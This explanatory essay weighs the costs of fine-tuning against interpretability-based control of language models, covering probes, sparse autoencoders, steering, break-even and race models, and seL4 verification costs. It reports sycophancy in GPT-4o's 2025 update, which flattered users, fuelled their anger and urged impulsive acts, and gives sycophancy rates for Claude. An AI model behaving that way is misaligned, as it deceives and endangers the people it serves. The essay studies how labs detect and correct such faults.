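# Will AI labs pay the upfront cost of interpretability-based model control?

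## Two ways to correct a model's behaviour

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their behaviour from training, not from lines of code that a lab could repair. A lab first trains a neural network to predict text. It then trains the network further on examples and rewards, a stage called post-training, until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. If the finished model does something the lab dislikes, the lab can train it more on chosen examples or rewards, which is called fine-tuning. Or it can look for the fault in the numbers the network computes as it runs, and detect, explain or change the behaviour there, which is called interpretability-based control. Fine-tuning is quick and every lab already does it, while interpretability-based control needs tools that cost a lot upfront.

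A 2025 fault in GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows how the two differ in practice. After OpenAI released an update in late April, the model began to flatter people, a fault researchers call sycophancy. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. Agreement alone does not count as sycophancy, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses a claim, a preference or a self-assessment that the context gives it reason to correct.

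OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday its staff could see the problem, and that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither step repaired the new model. A rollback discards any improvements the update made. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that editing a system prompt has less effect on a model's answers than post-training does. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released that August, to avoid the behaviour.

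### The fine-tuning fix, step by step

The work begins with examples, as Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations and used an automatic classifier to pick out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of the ones about relationships. Looking for triggers, staff found that users pushed back more often in relationship conversations than elsewhere, and that pushback raised the rate of sycophancy from 9% to 18%. Anthropic then used these patterns to build synthetic scenarios in which, for instance, a user disputes the first answer or gives a lot of detail from one side of a quarrel.

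Examples are cheap. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human preference label (a person's choice between two answers) at about $1.30, and a synthetic one at 1 to 2 cents. In their experiments on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. Human labels can cost more, and Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* gives $5 to $20 each, compared with less than a cent for feedback from an AI. Specialist judgement adds to the expense. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*).

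Labs have several methods for the next step, training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (*Large Language Models*, 2026) uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each synthetic scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

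The computing bill for a small correction is modest. The developers of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) ran what they call a behavioural correction on about 12,000 pairs of answers. It took 14 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) on a model with 8 billion parameters; a similar run on a 30-billion-parameter model took 115. At $14.21 an hour, the rate for Nvidia's B200 chip in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), those runs would cost about $200 and $1,600. Reinforcement learning on a larger model costs more, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula:

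cost = (steps × seconds per step ÷ 3,600) × number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour

In its worked example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 64 older chips takes 10,000 steps of 45 seconds each, or 125 hours. At $1.20 per chip per hour, that costs $9,600. Training the largest commercial models would cost more, though outsiders can only guess how much.

The lab then re-tests the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 test messages that invite sycophantic replies. If a grading model reads 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and writes 500 for each reply, grading the whole set would cost about $30 at the October 2026 prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which are $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Anthropic used a harder test. It gave the new model the opening of real conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic, as though the new model had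 written those replies. The new model's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of the previous model. OpenAI's sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, and in early trials on live traffic sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

Releasing an update takes mostly staff time. At OpenAI, experienced testers talk with each candidate model, the company runs safety evaluations, and then a small group of users tries the new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI put five major updates to GPT-4o through a process like this in about a year.

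All these figures exclude the cost of the people and systems needed to make a correction. Interconnects estimates that post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 cost more than $50 million, with a team of about 200. A lab pays that fixed cost to have a product at all. A fix for flattery adds only a few more examples to an existing pipeline, and this low marginal cost accounts for much of fine-tuning's appeal.

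### What retraining leaves unknown

A successful re-test does not show why the fault arose. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues still described the source of sycophancy in language models as unresolved, and tested three possible causes. In three sets of human preference data, people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often where agreement was appropriate. Grading instructions that stressed values such as empathy raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points in a small model. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised it by about 7 points across 14 models.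 Each cause would need a different fix, but a lab can train against the symptom without finding out which cause is responsible. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of its improvement came from the new training data, because so much else changed between the two models.

The lab also does not learn whether the fault persists in other settings. Researchers have fine-tuned models on synthetic examples of candid answers and tested them in very different settings. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), this cut a small model's sycophancy from 24% to 1% on 100 test items of the same kind as the training data. In *BrokenMath* (2025), where the task was to prove mathematical statements, some of them false, the rate fell only from 55.5% to 50.9%. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is not clean, but it is a reason to distrust a good score from a single kind of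 test.

Training can also impair abilities it wasn't meant to change. When Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned one model on a few hundred human-labelled summaries, its summaries' win rate fell from 41% to 20%, and the model needed about 6,000 examples to recover. GPT-4o's flattery was also a side effect of training for other goals. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the scores it did collect looked good. OpenAI launched the model even though some of its expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

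### Working on the internals

In the other approach, a lab runs the model on conversations with and without the fault, records the model's internal activity, and looks for a pattern that represents the fault. The lab can then monitor for that pattern, counteract it, or use it to decide what to train on.

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a vector, for every token. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations are computed anew for each input. They carry a great deal of information about the computation, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people can't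 understand the raw lists by looking at them. To study flattery, a lab would record the vectors for many flattering answers and many candid ones.

A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to estimate whether a given concept is present. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector *x* by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and converts the total into a probability: *p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the offset *b* on labelled examples, so they have to know beforehand which concept they are looking for. Running a trained probe takes little computing because the model produces the activations anyway. A probe that works shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model's answer depends on it.

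Sparse autoencoders suit a lab that does not know in advance what to look for. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls this problem superposition and lists it among the main obstacles to interpretability. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break activations into many separate features, few of which are active at once. It turns the vector *x* into a much longer list *f*, then rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from that list. Training commonly minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λΣ|*f*|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. A person or another model then has to label each feature by reading the passages that activate it, and may find one that tracks flattery.

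Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding to or subtracting from its activations. In a simple version, researchers subtract the average activation vector for candid answers from the average for flattering ones to get a direction *v*. They then reduce flattery by replacing the activation vector *x* with *x* − α*v*, where α sets the strength. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses directions that represent general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, instead of finding one for flattery. The method still required tuning the strength for each task, and the paper did not test whether steering preserved the model's general abilities.

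Findings from inside a model can also guide fine-tuning, so a lab can combine the two approaches. One method, used as a baseline in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), identifies the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose activity correlates most with sycophancy, and focuses the training on them. A lab could also score candidate training data by how far each example pushes the model towards flattery, and drop the worst examples before training. With a reliable measure, OpenAI might have caught the problem with its thumbs-up data this way.

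### Four levels of ambition

Interpretability-based control covers projects of very different size, and "will labs pay" has a separate answer for each.

Monitoring single concepts takes the least work. The lab picks a concept it worries about, gathers labelled examples, fits a probe and runs it on live conversations. Most of the work is gathering the examples and building a way to read activations in a working product. The lab must also fit the probe again for each new model.

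An audit before release is open-ended, and the auditors may not know what they will find. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of language models trained so that one turns activations into a text description and the other turns the description back into activations. Both start as copies of the model under study, so training them costs more when that model is larger. The lab also pays for the auditors' time, but it pays once per release and adds nothing to the cost of each conversation.

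Intervening on a model's internals, during training or in use, changes what customers receive. The lab has to locate the fault and show that everything else still works after the intervention, which requires most of the re-testing that fine-tuning does.

Fully understanding a model would mean breaking its whole network into parts that people can interpret and explaining how those parts together produce its behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes methods that require laborious analysis by specialists and are still largely limited to small or simplified models. Two of the leading teams have moved away from pursuing full understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026)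 reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, with a horizon of 6 to 18 months.

### The comparison with software

Software companies have faced a similar choice for decades. They usually test a program on some inputs, ship it, and patch it when users complain, much as OpenAI did in April 2025. Two more expensive methods can give stronger assurance. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program or chip meets a precise written specification of what it is supposed to do. The proof covers every case within the specification, including those nobody tested. Static analysis automatically searches program code for faults without running it. It takes much less effort than a proof, but programmers lose time to false positives, which are warnings about things that are not faults. Interpretability resembles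 both methods because it is an expensive means of assurance that competes with cheap testing and patching. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also likens the work itself to reverse-engineering software.

The comparison is weakest on specifications. An engineer can state exactly what a sorting program must do, which is to return the same items in order, but nobody has an equally exact definition of flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy in ordinary prose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed seven categories for the validity of a user's claim and seven more for the model's response, and their automatic grader's labels still differed from those of the majority of human labellers on 24 of 299 examples. That level of agreement is respectable for a measurement, but a proof needs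 a definition that leaves no room for judgement. Static analysis is the closer parallel, at least for monitoring, because it can look for faults common to almost any program, such as reading past the end of a list, without a full account of what the program is meant to do.

Software also usually keeps most of its code from one version to the next, so some of the earlier analysis still applies. But a newly trained model has new parameters and activations, so a lab may have to pay for much of its interpretability work again.

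## When an upfront cost pays back

A lab recovers the upfront cost of interpretability tools only if it uses them often enough in the time it has. A short formula gives the number of uses needed, but it omits several costs and benefits that may matter more than those it includes.

### The break-even number

Let F be the fixed cost of the tools, meaning everything the lab must spend before it can use them once. Let c_f be the cost of correcting one fault by fine-tuning, and c_i the cost of correcting it with the tools. After n faults the lab has spent n × c_f if it fine-tuned every time, or F + n × c_i if it built the tools. The two totals are equal at

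n* = F / (c_f − c_i)

With fewer faults than this, fine-tuning is cheaper. With more, the tools are.

Suppose, for illustration, that the tools cost $20 million, a fix with fine-tuning costs $200,000, and a fix with the tools costs $50,000. Most of the $200,000 would go to staff time and testing, not computing. Each fix made with the tools would save $150,000, so the tools would pay for themselves after about 133 fixes. OpenAI updated GPT-4o five times in a year. At that pace, each update would need about 27 such fixes for the tools to pay for themselves within a year.

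The break-even number depends heavily on the gap between the two costs per fix. If a fine-tuning fix cost $60,000 instead, the saving would shrink to $10,000 and break-even would rise to 2,000 fixes. If c_i is no lower than c_f, cost savings alone will never repay F. That could easily happen, because a lab has to re-test the model after either kind of fix. The tools may also fail. If the lab gives them an even chance of working, the expected saving per fix in the original example halves and the break-even number doubles to 267.

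Tools that save nothing per fix can still be worth having if the fixes are better. Let v be the value to the lab of the failures that each tool-made fix avoids and a fine-tuned one would not. The formula becomes

n* = F / (c_f − c_i + v)

If a fix costs $200,000 with or without the tools, but each fix made with them saves the lab an average of $400,000 in later problems, the tools pay back their upfront cost after 50 fixes. For instance, a fix that removed the cause of a model's flattery might prevent the next rollback. These savings, v, are hard to measure because nobody observes the failures that did not happen.

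Monitoring involves many more uses, because each conversation checked counts as one. Having a second model such as GPT-6 Sol check a conversation costs about 0.9 cents. If a probe could do the same job for almost nothing, a $1 million probe system would pay back after about 110 million conversations. A chatbot with 500 million weekly users would reach that total within two days even if each user held only one conversation a week. A lab might check only a sample of conversations or use a cheaper model to read them, and either would delay break-even. But the contrast with 133 separate corrections would still hold.

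### Paying again for each new model

A lab that replaces its model has to pay part of the fixed cost again. Call that part the rebuild share, r. Over M models the total fixed cost is F × (1 + r × (M − 1)): the full price once, then a fraction of it for each later model. With the same illustrative figures and four models, the totals are:

| Rebuild share | Total fixed cost | Break-even fixes per model |
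|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | 33 |
| 0.5 | $50 million | 83 |
| 1 | $80 million | 133 |

If nothing carries over, a longer planning horizon doesn't help, and the lab needs 133 fixes from every model to break even. If half carries over, the number falls to 83. However many models follow, it can't fall below r times the original break-even number, or about 67 fixes per model, because the lab still pays $10 million for each new model.

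The share of the upfront cost that a lab must repeat for each new model depends on what it built. It can reuse labelled examples, software for reading activations and the skill of its staff. It generally has to refit probes, retrain sparse autoencoders and record new activations, and collecting activations from a large model takes a great deal of computing. A lab can therefore lower its costs by choosing tools that are easy to refit, even if they explain less.

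### What a delay costs

A lab earns nothing from a new model while interpretability work delays its release. Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of how large the lost earnings could be. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, it takes in the full $20 million price of the tools in the example in under three hours.

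A one-day delay costs a lab only part of a day's revenue, because most customers keep paying for the old model. The lab loses the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, minus the cost of the computing needed to serve it. Anthropic's average daily revenue rose by about $57 million between the second and third quarters. If all of that growth had arrived one day later, the company would have lost roughly $57 million in sales, or less than a third of a day's revenue. Delaying a single model probably costs well below that, since some of the growth presumably came from customers using existing models more.

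Customers also don't leave when a lab falls behind for a few days. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, at six to 12 months. It adds that switching costs don't fade in the same way, because business customers have built Claude into their own software. But falling behind for a whole quarter can slow a lab's growth. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'.

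Delaying a release adds to the fixed cost. If the interpretability work holds up a release by five days, at an assumed $5 million a day, the fixed cost rises from $20 million to $45 million, and break-even on one model rises from 133 fixes to 300. The cost of each day's delay rises quickly for a fast-growing lab. Anthropic's revenue a year earlier was $1.4 billion a quarter, so the value of a day has risen about twelvefold, while $20 million has become much easier to afford.

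That favours work that does not have to finish before launch. A lab can fit a probe while testers are trying the model, or after release, without delaying the launch. An audit that must finish first can cause a delay, but it may also prevent one, because a tool that located a fault at the first attempt could save the lab several rounds of retraining.

### Scarce staff and unrewarded prevention

The few people who can build these tools could work on a lab's next model instead, so their real cost to the lab is the value of that work. If $10 million of the $20 million is pay, and those people would have produced $30 million of value elsewhere, then F is really $40 million and break-even doubles. AI may ease the shortage. Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also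 warned that misbehaving models could undermine that work, so it would still need people to check it.

Managers may neglect such an investment even when it would be worthwhile. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies, from carmakers to semiconductor firms, that had tried to improve how they worked. In its model, output depends on how many hours people work and how capable their process is. Working longer hours raises output immediately but only while the longer hours last, whereas improving the process raises the output of every later hour after a delay of a few months for simple processes and sometimes several years for complicated ones such as product development. Until then, output is lower because the people improving the process are not producing anything.

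A manager who is behind on a target therefore tends to press for more work. Staff find the hours by skipping maintenance, training and documentation, which seems to work at first because capability erodes slowly. In one of the paper's examples, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers supply two by wasting less time and four by cutting back on improvement work. The manager credits the pressure for all six hours and so overestimates its effect threefold. When the process later deteriorates, the manager applies more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Promotions reinforce it, because firms notice people who rescue troubled projects and overlook those who prevent the trouble.

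The same could happen in an AI lab. OpenAI publicly withdrew its flattering update. If a monitoring tool had exposed the flattery before launch, there would have been no incident, and the tool's builders would have struggled to prove they had prevented one. Repenning and Sterman also note that improvements don't last as long where products and staff change quickly, as they do in AI labs.

Their argument assumes that the neglected improvement would have worked and that the firm has no staff to spare, and neither is certain. They acknowledge that improvement efforts often miss the root cause of a problem. And if cutting corners did so much damage, more firms should collapse. *Making the Numbers?*, a later paper, calls this "the Puzzle of Only Occasional Disaster" in its subtitle. Perhaps a firm with capability in reserve can cut corners for years without lasting harm, while a firm with little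 reserve declines. A separate interpretability team, like those at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, offers some protection, provided the lab doesn't reassign its members before each launch.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

The term v includes only failures that cost the lab money. Other people, including some who never used the product, also bear some of the harm, which economists call a negative externality. Suppose each better fix avoids $1 million of harm, of which the lab would bear $100,000 through lost customers and lawsuits. Adding that $100,000 to the $150,000 saved on each fix lowers the lab's break-even to 80 fixes. If the lab counted all the harm, break-even would be about 17. A lab that expects to make 50 fixes would therefore lose money on the tools, even though they would be well worth building for society as a whole.

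*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives several reasons to expect the lab's share to be small. Buyers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, so they can't pay more for a safer one. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to trace to one company. Others could be too large for any company to pay for, and a company's own losses stop when it runs out of money. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, quoted by Nolan, that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

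This reasoning assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues use that assumption as a worst case but don't believe it, since the people who run and staff AI companies often care about the effects of their products. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The directors decide how much weight each interest gets, so this duty permits spending on outsiders' safety but doesn't set an amount. Liability and regulation could make labs pay for more of the harm they cause.

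Interpretability could itself raise v. According to Askell and colleagues, buyers and regulators can't tell safe systems from unsafe ones partly because neural networks are so hard to explain. If a lab's tools produced evidence that outsiders could check, customers would have something to pay extra for.

### Races between labs

Competition can reduce safety spending even at a lab that would prefer to spend more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between N teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad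 as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that trims its precautions by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But trimming also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which make up 1/N of the total. The team stops trimming when the gain equals the loss, that is, when s × e / μ = 1/N, so

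s = μ / (e × N)

with a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle on precautions of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2 and an 80% chance. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether. Information has a less intuitive effect. If the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises to 67%. When everyone's capability is public, for example, a leader with only a narrow lead cannot afford many precautions.

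The quantity μ matters most for interpretability. It is high when a team gains little by skimping on precautions compared with being good at building AI, and risk is lower when μ is high. A lab gains little by dropping interpretability work that can run alongside the rest of development, but it gains more by dropping an audit that delays a launch.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race ends when one team finishes and that this team wins everything. Askell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a weaker assumption, that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they allow that the race may go on indefinitely. They also concede that moving first may bring no advantage, since late entrants can build on the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait for the rules to become clear. Drug companies also gain from speed, but they don't race to the bottom on safety.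 The most plausible explanation Askell and colleagues can find is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made failures expensive for the companies.

Competition between AI labs in 2026 looks more like an endless race than a sprint, because benchmark leads fade quickly. Labs also feel the pressure to keep up. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic won't slow its development unless the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research. This is weak evidence about interpretability, because slowing down costs vastly more than a $20 million set of tools. Askell and colleagues think companies are more likely to cooperate when they would lose little if their rivals failed to do their part. A lab would risk little by building monitoring tools when its rivals build none, but it could lose its market if it paused alone.

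### Reasons to wait

Even a lab that expects interpretability tools to pay back may do better to build them later. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed a general theory of investments that are irreversible and have uncertain benefits. A firm considering such an investment holds something like a financial option, the right but not the obligation to invest. Investing uses up the option, and Pindyck counts the lost chance to wait for new information as part of the cost.

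Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that tools cost $20 million and are equally likely to turn out to be worth $40 million or $10 million. Their expected value is $25 million, so building them now yields an expected gain of $5 million. If the lab will learn their value in a year, it can wait and build them only if they are worth $40 million. Waiting gives it an even chance of gaining $20 million, which is an expected gain of $10 million. The lab should therefore wait unless a year without the tools would cost it more than $5 million.

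McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when a firm should invest if benefits and costs both change unpredictably. In the standard version of the model, the firm should invest once the benefits reach β / (β − 1) times the cost, where β is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty rises. They found that with reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost, which corresponds to a β of 2. Under this rule, the lab in the worked example should build only if it expects at least 267 fixes, instead of 133.

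Falling prices strengthen the case for delay. If the price of the tools drops by 30% a year, a lab that waits a year saves $6 million but gives up $150,000 for each fix it would have made with the tools that year. If it would have made fewer than 40 fixes, the saving is larger and the lab should wait. Such a drop is plausible, since the price of formal proofs has been falling.

A lab that waits may also be able to copy other labs' interpretability tools. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) argues that much of the expense of developing models lies in finding out what works, which a competitor who learns the answer can skip. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to devote a larger share of their research computing to final training runs. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI and 22.6% at MiniMax, a smaller Chinese company, which fits that expectation,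 but Z.ai, another Chinese company, doesn't clearly fit it at 12.3%. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. A lab that copied interpretability tools would save only on methods and software, and would still have to fit them to its own model.

A lab learns much of what it needs to know about interpretability tools by trying them on its own models, and prices fall because someone pays for the early versions. The argument for waiting, however, assumes that useful information arrives whether or not the lab spends anything. If every lab waits for another to go first, none of them learns much. A lab could instead start with a probe for a single concept, which costs far less than a full set of tools and helps the lab decide whether to buy more. The theory supports small first steps like this because they provide information and leave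 the larger choice open.

### What speeds adoption

Economists have studied how quickly farmers and firms took up older technologies once they became available. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, looked at why some parts of the United States switched to hybrid seed much sooner than others. He fitted a logistic curve to the data for each area:

P = K / (1 + exp(−(a + b × t)))

P is the share of corn planted with hybrid seed at time t, K is the ceiling it eventually reaches, b is how fast the share rises, and a determines when the rise begins. The curve is S-shaped, with a slow start, a rapid middle and a slow finish. Griliches (1960) pointed out that combines, balers and other farm machines had spread in the same way.

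Farmers switched faster where hybrid seed was more profitable, which explained much of the difference between areas. Seed producers also had to breed hybrids suited to each area, and that research was more likely to be profitable where the market was larger. An interpretability team faces a similar problem when it refits its tools to each model, and has the same reason to start with the most widely used models.

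*Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) used twelve innovations in four industries to test a model of how techniques spread from one firm to another. In the model, firms adopt a technique sooner if it is more profitable and if more of their competitors already use it, and later if it requires a larger investment. The size of the investment is the obstacle for interpretability. Competitors' use could speed its adoption, because leading labs publish accounts of how they tested each new model and read one another's.

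All this assumes that adopters can see the profit. A farmer could compare two harvests, but a lab can't compare the failures it had with the ones it avoided, which suggests that labs will adopt interpretability more slowly than its true value justifies. Looking back on his study, however, Griliches gave more weight to the technology itself, naming the rising relative yields of hybrid seed and its falling price as the major forces behind its spread. On that reading, adoption may be slow because the early product is too expensive for what it does, rather than because buyers fail to see its value. Labs that hold back from interpretability today could be right to do so and still buy it later.

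The size of the buyer matters too. Mansfield (1963), in *The Speed of Response of Firms to New Techniques*, examined size and profitability as influences on how fast firms respond. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 at about $5 billion, against $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai over later 12-month periods. Tools costing $20 million would have added 0.4% to this spending at OpenAI, 14% at MiniMax and 9% at Z.ai. The largest labs can treat the upfront cost as a minor experiment, but at a small lab it would displace much of the work on the next model.

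## seL4 and the price of a proof, from 2009 to 2026

In 2009 a team in Sydney proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. The proof took specialists years, and for most of the next 17 years few companies used the kernel or proved anything similar about their own code. In 2026, AI models began to write proofs about real software in weeks.

### What the team proved

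A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can compromise every program on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), a professor at UNSW Sydney and one of seL4's creators, applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that each of these systems must contain thousands of bugs.

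seL4 avoids most of this risk by being small. It is a microkernel, which means it leaves out everything that an ordinary program could do instead. It controls access to memory and processor time and passes messages between programs. File storage, networking and device drivers run outside it, in separate programs that seL4 keeps from interfering with one another. The kernel itself has only about 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

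The central result is called functional correctness. The team wrote a specification of what the kernel should do and proved that

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right, so the code (in the programming language C) can't do anything the specification rules out. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* describes two stages of the proof. The first connected the specification to a detailed design that mostly matched the code one-to-one, and the second connected that design to the code. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. Among other things, the proof rules out buffer overflows in the kernel, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory and may let an attacker in.

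In the 2009 proof, the team assumed that the hardware worked as documented and that the compiler (which turns C into machine code), the boot code and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct. It later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the machine code matched the C. It also proved that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. But the proofs still cover only a single processor core, and they don't rule out timing leaks, where an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes. No proof can show that a specification is what people wanted, because their expectations are informal.

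*Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 160 bugs in the C code. Testing and student projects had found 16 of them before verification began in earnest, and the other 144 turned up during verification. A skilled team's early tests had therefore missed most of the bugs. More testing would surely have found some of the 144, so these figures don't measure how much better proof is than testing.

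### What it cost

The usual figure for the whole effort is 25 person-years. According to Klein, about 12 of these went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest went into tools, proof libraries and a mathematical model of the C language that later projects could reuse. The total also included exploratory work that the team never used. Klein thought the same team could verify a similar kernel in 10 person-years, or perhaps 8.

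Published costs per line range from about $200 to $700, mainly because they cover different things. Two other sources help explain the range. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues wrote *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (2014) for General Dynamics, a defence contractor, and NICTA, the Australian institute where the team worked. Heiser compared seL4 with conventional kernels in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), on his blog, microkerneldude.

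| Cost per line | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $700 | All 25 person-years, including tools and abandoned work | Klein |
| Under $350 | The 12 person-years on the kernel proof | Klein |
| $362 | The correctness proof | Potts and colleagues |
| $440 | The correctness proof plus $78 for security proofs | Potts and colleagues |
| Under $400 | Design, code and proof, without one-off tools and libraries | microkerneldude |
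| About $230 | Estimate for a repeat by the same team | Klein |
| About $200 | Estimate for a similar project in 2014 | Potts and colleagues |

So the $700 figure includes the one-off cost of learning how to do such proofs, and the figures near $350 mostly exclude it. At $700 a line, the 8,700-line kernel comes to about $6 million, roughly half of which was one-off. These cost categories aren't precise. For example, Trustworthy Systems includes design, documentation and coding in the 25 person-years, whereas Klein attributes all 25 to verification.

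seL4's developers liked to compare these figures with a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for conventional certification at level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme with seven levels for evaluating the security of products. At that rate seL4 would have cost $8.7 million, with weaker assurance at the end. But the $1,000 comes from an estimate by Green Hills, a company that sold a competing kernel, and it covers everything from design to the certificate. Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair", partly because verification is only one part of certification.

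Few software makers were paying $1,000 a line, so a more relevant comparison for them is Pistachio, an unverified kernel from a similar university setting. It was two to three times cheaper than seL4, which implies roughly $130 to $200 a line. Potts and colleagues argued in 2014 that repeating the seL4 proof would cost about as much as low-assurance software of the same kind, and that affordability was "no longer a barrier". They were relying on a forecast, and they had an interest in that conclusion because General Dynamics planned to put seL4 in its products.

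Larger programs would have taken more work per line. Heiser reports that the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes four times the work. Splitting a specification into *k* equal, independent parts would at best divide the work by *k*, so ten parts would take a tenth of the work. Engineers could do little of this with seL4 because its functions depend so heavily on one another. Klein considered full verification infeasible for systems with millions of lines of code.

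Klein suggested designing systems so that most of the code doesn't need a proof. In one of his examples, a device connects a terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between them. It contains copies of Linux, each with about a million lines of code. These are assumed to be hostile and seL4 confines them, so the only other component that has to be trustworthy has about 2,000 lines.

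Before AI could write proofs, researchers tried to reduce the effort a proof took by designing better programming languages. Heiser's group developed one called Cogent, which generates part of the proof along with the code. For two file system functions, it reduced the effort from 1.4 to 0.6 person-years per thousand lines. The functions totaled only 500 lines, so the reduction might not have held for a larger program.

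### Why most software makers passed it by

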